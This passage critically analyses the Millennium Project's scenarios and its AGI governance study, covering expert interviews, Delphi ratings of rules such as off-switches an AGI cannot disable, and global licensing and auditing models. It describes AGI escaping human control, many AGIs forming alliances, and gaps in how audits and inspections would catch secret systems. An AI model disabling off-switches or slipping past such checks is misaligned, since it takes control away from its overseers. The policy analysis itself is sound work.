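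"Future Despair" has the same technology but much worse politics. Governments have no long-term plans, and unemployment passes 15–20% in the early 2020s, which did not happen. AGI again arrives in the 2030s, but developers compete so hard that they add few safeguards such as off-switches. Criminals use AI to steal money and fix elections, and autonomous weapons kill thousands of unemployed demonstrators. Some of the AGI then evolves beyond human control into what the narrator calls a new intelligent species living in cyberspace. An alliance of governments, companies and universities fails to contain it. People start a religion to explain events they suspect superintelligence of causing. This is the only scenario of the three in which unemployment and loss of control clearly make each other worse. Unemployed people riot and burn AI laboratories, and the governments that might have supervised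 AI are too weak to do so.

In "If Humans Were Free", AGI emerges in the mid-2030s and coordinates many narrow systems that run transport, waste disposal and flood control. This lowers the cost of living until countries can afford a basic income. (Under Challenge 7, the same edition says this might be possible by 2030 and refers readers to the scenarios, where it mostly happens about five years later.) As in "It's Complicated", four billion people have work, but three billion of them are now self-employed. Another billion work in the informal economy, and the last billion are "in transition to self-employment". This scenario is much happier mainly because the basic income makes self-employment and gaps between jobs less frightening.

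In the scenario, 20% of the new money for that income comes from closing tax havens, 11% from taxing and licensing robots, and 11% from carbon and other pollution taxes. The narrator later says, however, that carbon taxes now raise almost nothing because renewable energy has been so successful. The breakdown shows what kinds of tax the project had in mind, but it is not the financial projection that Glenn and Florescu had found missing in 2015.

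"If Humans Were Free" also has the most detailed account of how people might keep superintelligence friendly. In the 2020s, one movement tries to stop all AGI research and another tries to prove that AGI can be ethical. The first fails, but the pressure forces developers to cooperate on AGI that will produce a benign superintelligence. By 2050, people depend on a superintelligence they do not fully understand. This does not trouble the narrator, because people also depend on nature without fully understanding it. The comparison is not very reassuring, since nature has no goals and cannot plan around people's attempts to stop it. In the scenario, voluntary cooperation also avoids government regulation, which it says would have been too slow, but by 2024 the Millennium Project itself was warning about unregulated AGI.

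AGI arrives in the 2030s in all three scenarios. None covers the possibility that AGI proves impossible, or that it arrives in the 2020s, before governments have had another decade to prepare. The scenarios also assume, as the project had before, that AI would owe much to brain research. Their best prediction about timing is in "It's Complicated", where narrow AI becomes widespread around 2025. Glenn has since become more optimistic about the economic change. In "If Humans Were Free", the move to a self-actualization economy is under way in 2050, but in a later contribution to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Theme 5*, Glenn wrote that it would ideally begin by 2040.

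### From scenarios to actions

The project wrote the scenarios for national planning workshops to respond to. By the 2017 edition, the Nodes had held 24 workshops in 17 countries. Participants generally split into five groups, on education, government, business and labour, science and technology, and culture. Glenn and Florescu combined the participants' ideas with those in the scenarios into a list of about 100 suggestions. A German workshop wanted a tax on work done by robots, and a South Korean one proposed unions for people who run one-person businesses. Participants in Israel pointed out that countries should coordinate before introducing a basic income, or people would migrate to the countries that offered one.

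Most of these suggestions concern income, training and attitudes to work. Apart from setting up ISTO, which appears in three of the five lists, none would do much to keep AGI under human control, even though one of the three scenarios ends with control already lost. This is understandable because the study was meant to find strategies for employment, but the participants had read about the loss of control as well as the loss of jobs.

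The project then turned the study into a separate book, *Work/Technology 2050: Scenarios and Actions*. Futurists and other experts assessed 93 actions in five more Real-Time Delphis, according to the Millennium Project's *Publications*. In *Additional Reading*, Erwin counts nine Delphis in all over three years. The five new ones covered the same subjects as the workshop groups, with the arts and media added to culture, and none was specifically about controlling AI.

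## The AGI governance chapter of State of the Future 20.0

Chapter 3 of the 2024 edition grew out of an argument that it would be wise to start work on AGI governance at once. Glenn (2021) wrote in *Transition from Artificial Narrow to Artificial General Intelligence Governance* that some people working on AGI thought it possible within ten years, and that negotiating international agreements, designing a system to govern AGI and starting to run it would probably take just as long. In October 2021, Glenn (2021) raised the subject with the OECD's government foresight community in *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*. Four years earlier, the project had only suggested exploring what a global agreement on AI might contain.

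The argument should appeal even to people who doubt that AGI is near, because it needs only a reasonable chance of early AGI and the near certainty of slow diplomacy. But estimates of the time needed for a treaty and the time available soon diverged. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a February 2023 paper for the European Commission, Glenn allowed "ten, twenty, or more years" for a treaty and a system to enforce it. When the Millennium Project announced the new edition in September 2024, it warned that "we may have just three years to get it right". If both estimates are correct, the treaty will come years too late, so governance is more urgent but a treaty is a less reliable way to achieve it.

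In the executive summary, the Millennium Project argues that AGI could arrive within this decade and that the governments and companies racing to build it may cut corners on safety. It warns that thousands of unregulated AGIs might then communicate, compete and form alliances too sophisticated for people to understand, and that superintelligence beyond anyone's control could emerge as a result.

People more often fear that one laboratory will lose control of one machine. In the summary, Glenn and his co-authors do not explain why many AGIs together would produce superintelligence rather than chaos. Glenn was more cautious in his 2023 paper, where he wrote that superintelligence might follow AGI almost immediately, after some years, or never.

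Elsewhere in the edition, AI is less prominent or presented more positively. It appears under Challenge 6 and in the parts on 2045 and on robots. The executive summary has one sentence on the "beautiful futures" of 2045 and none on the robots.

### Phase 1: 55 experts and 22 questions

The chapter's first half comes from the Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). The project's steering committee wrote 22 questions about how AGI might emerge, what values it should have, and how people could govern and control it. The committee then chose 55 experts and "thought leaders" from North America, Europe, China and Russia.

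Some of the 55 gave interviews and some replied in writing. The researchers took the views of others from online statements, and did not consistently mark where each answer came from. The list of names includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". Elon Musk's comments have links to videos. Bill Gates's comment has no source, so readers cannot tell whether he ever saw the questions. Sundar Pichai of Google is on the list, but no answer appears under his name. Two of the answers are from ChatGPT, which is not on the list.

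Later accounts dropped these distinctions. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the Millennium Project's report on Phase 2, says that the staff submitted the questions to all 55 experts. *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), SAFN's press release for Glenn's later book, advertises "input" from Musk, Altman and Gates. Quoting public statements is a reasonable way to collect opinions, but Altman, at least, was talking to other audiences about other questions.

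The coverage is also uneven, because respondents chose which questions to answer. The chapter includes answers from 31 people on how AGI might develop, but only four, one of which is "This interview!", on where the best work on governing it was taking place.

Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, disagreed with several of the other experts. He thought people had already solved alignment (making an AI's goals match human values) in theory, since a chatbot can usually say what an ethical person would do, and that the hard part was getting governments and companies to use AI for good. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that a superintelligence would know what people want, but wrote that "the entire difficulty is getting a superintelligence to care." The chatbot example does not settle this, because an AI that can describe ethical behavior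 might not behave ethically if it had power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, so that they would ask permission before doing anything harmful and let people switch them off.

Opinions also differed on whether to pause AI development. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories to stop work on anything beyond GPT-4 for six months, partly to find out whether they could stop. Gates thought a pause would hold back the "good guys" while others carried on. The Future of Life Institute was one of the two funders of Phase 1, though the project gave ample coverage to people who disagreed with the institute.

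Goertzel and an anonymous retired OECD specialist in AGI risk both thought that stopping everyone from building dangerous AGI would require sweeping coercive powers. The specialist wanted absolute powers, including the right to invade a country and replace its leaders. Goertzel opposed trying to control AGI worldwide because he thought it would need "1984-style fascist enforcement". They disagreed about whether uncontrolled AGI would be worse than such enforcement. The specialist thought it would probably mean extinction, whereas Goertzel expected AGI to turn out better if many people could take part in shaping it.

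### Phase 2: rating the rules

The project put its proposed requirements for governing AGI to a wider panel in a Real-Time Delphi from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants scored each requirement on a scale whose top mark was 10, and the staff ranked the requirements by the share of people who gave a 9 or 10. These are the top three and bottom three, with two from the middle:

| Proposed requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
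|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| No unauthorised person or machine can operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| AGIs respect Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
| Developers prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Software inside every AGI allows continuous auditing in real time | 29% |
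| An AGI has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance | 28% |

The published totals for this survey vary. According to the survey report, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) gives 335 people from 65 countries, probably the same group after a small correction. Some accounts give 47 countries, the number in the survey report's list of participants. The 2024 executive summary gives 299 participants, which matches none of these figures, and does not explain the number. The survey contained 41 requirements, not counting a line for "Others", so the 40 in some accounts is presumably rounded.

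The panel was not very representative even of people who think about AI. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. About 39% of participants were from Europe and 3% from Africa. Many were futurists or people from the project's Nodes, and the list of participants includes Glenn and Gordon. Some of the requirements were also Glenn's, so the people running the survey were partly assessing their own ideas. The 2023 paper for the European Commission had already proposed that an AGI should be unable to turn off its off-switch, keep a log like a flight recorder, and distinguish "how we act vs. how we should act".

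The ratings also do not measure whether a rule would work. Participants rated Asimov's laws slightly higher than requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe, although one participant pointed out that the laws are a plot device and that Asimov's own stories show them failing. Participants did not have to choose between rules or consider their cost. The staff published only the share of 9s and 10s, so a rule that most people rated 8 looks the same as one that most people rated very low.

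The ratings show broad support for off-switches and for making AI identify itself. They are less useful for choosing among harder proposals, and the project did not follow them closely. Its summary of recommendations includes the three lowest-rated requirements in the table. Continuous auditing, which got 29%, is central to Glenn's plan.

### Five ways to govern AGI

Participants also rated the effectiveness of five models of global governance from "very low" to "very high". Between 179 and 190 people rated each model, fewer than the larger totals suggest.

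| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Main objection from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses, academics and NGOs, working with narrow AI systems that carry out the rules | 51% | 20% | Narrow AI could not judge whether an AGI had broken an ethical principle, and people could not oversee millions of AGIs |
| A UN AGI agency, with some tasks for existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 24% | International organisations are too slow and political |
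| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | If nobody owns it, nobody is accountable |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few internationally supervised computing centres | 42% | 36% | Countries outside the treaty could build AGI anyway |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | The boundary is unclear, so the divisions would overlap |

The winning model barely got a majority, with 90 of 179 people (50.3%). The published 51% comes from adding two rounded figures. The model is similar to one that Glenn had already said might be the most effective, though the hardest to set up.

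The UN agency received 85 favourable ratings and AGI that nobody owns received 84, though slightly different numbers of people rated each. The two ideas are nearly opposite, since AGI that nobody owns relies on having no central authority. The Millennium Project says most of the panel agreed that governance must be both global and national, with some preferring a decentralised system. That may be a fair summary of the comments, but the ratings suggest a more divided panel. The Project's example of decentralised AGI is Goertzel's SingularityNET, so participants may also have been judging a particular company.

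### How would anyone check?

Under the project's proposals, an AGI developer would have to prove that its system was safe and followed recognised values. A national government would then license the system, and a UN agency would certify that the country's licensing procedures were good enough. A UN convention on AI would set common rules. Because an AGI could rewrite its own code after it was licensed, built-in software would keep auditing it and pause it if it did something unexpected. Governments and the UN could cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders.

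Verification is probably the biggest problem with this plan. Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the UN Secretariat, explained in Phase 1 that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear technology because nuclear energy requires rare materials and specialised equipment, while AI researchers share their methods openly and many people can get the hardware. Someone could build a dangerous AI almost unnoticed. A Phase 2 participant added that international bodies had struggled to control even weapons that inspectors could physically examine.

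Glenn replies that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for nuclear weapons during an arms race, so the United States and China could do the same for AGI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued similarly in Phase 1 that rivals will negotiate if they have more to lose by staying away. This is a good answer to the claim that great powers never cooperate, but it does not answer Hogenhout, because the nuclear treaties depended on inspectors having something to find.

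Glenn proposes continuous auditing to check AGIs, but it would work only on those whose developers had installed the auditing software, and a secret project would leave it out. In his 2023 paper, he imagines Interpol immediately freezing any unlicensed AGI that is discovered, but he doesn't explain how it would be discovered. Supervising the most powerful chips would help more, as long as AGI needs large amounts of computing power, but that governance model received more low ratings from participants than any other.

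Military AGI is another large gap. The survey covered licensing only for "nonmilitary" systems, although 66% of participants gave a 9 or 10 to the UN agency being able to deter AGI arms races. One participant noticed the contradiction, and another expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research.

The retired OECD specialist more practically suggested starting with domestic laws where AGI is most likely to appear, probably in the United States. An agreement between the United States and China would come next, and other countries would join as they developed advanced AI. Although this would not solve the problem of secret projects, it could begin without waiting for nearly 200 countries to ratify a treaty.

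### The book, the scenarios and the United Nations

Glenn (2025) turned the first two phases into a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, he says that well-managed AGI could bring great advances in medicine, education and science. The opening chapters follow the Phase 1 questions in order, as shown in the contents list in Glenn's *Frontmatter*. David Wood, writing as dw2 (2025), called the book groundbreaking in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*. Wood is a friend of Glenn's, co-chairs the project's British Node and was on the team behind Phase 1.

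Phase 3 consists of five scenarios about governing AGI up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists Glenn, Wood, Goertzel, Jose Cordeiro and Mariana Todorova as their authors. It describes the scenarios as still in peer review, but the project's 2026 publication of all three phases presents them as finished. All of them except Goertzel were on the Phase 1 team, and he had answered most of the Phase 1 questions. The scenarios are therefore not an outside test of the project's proposals, though they may well differ a great deal, since Goertzel is much more sceptical of regulation than Glenn.

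The study also led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, to ask Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The other members were Bengio, Russell, Tallinn, Todorova, Lan Xue of China, José Villalobos of Costa Rica, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea and Renan Araujo of Brazil. They are a more specialised group than the Phase 2 participants, but they served in a personal capacity, so their report does not commit any government.

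SAFN's article *A Race Against Time*, which draws on Glenn's work, acknowledges that the United States and China are clashing over AI but calls for the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI immediately. Glenn made similar appeals in a November 2025 article for the Club of Rome and in Imagining the Digital Future's *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance* (2026). The project says there is still no international framework specifically for AGI. It now also runs online surveys in which people agree or disagree with short statements about how to govern AGI.

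### Three years to get it right

The three years in the September 2024 announcement end in September 2027. Estimates in Phase 1 had varied widely. Bart Selman of Cornell University thought general AI possible by 2025, and the retired OECD specialist thought it could come within one to five years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few years or maybe a decade, while Russell expected it to take perhaps two decades and possibly much longer. In its April 2024 survey report, the Millennium Project wrote that many AGI experts thought AGI could exist in three to five years, and the announcement five months later used the short end of that range. Glenn later estimated five to ten years, according to the Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Publishes New Article on AGI Governance* (2025), which would mean 2030 to 2035. The three years are therefore better read as the least time governments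 might have than as a forecast. Neither estimate leaves much time for diplomacy, since a ten-year process would not finish until 2031 even if governments had started work when Glenn first proposed it in April 2021.
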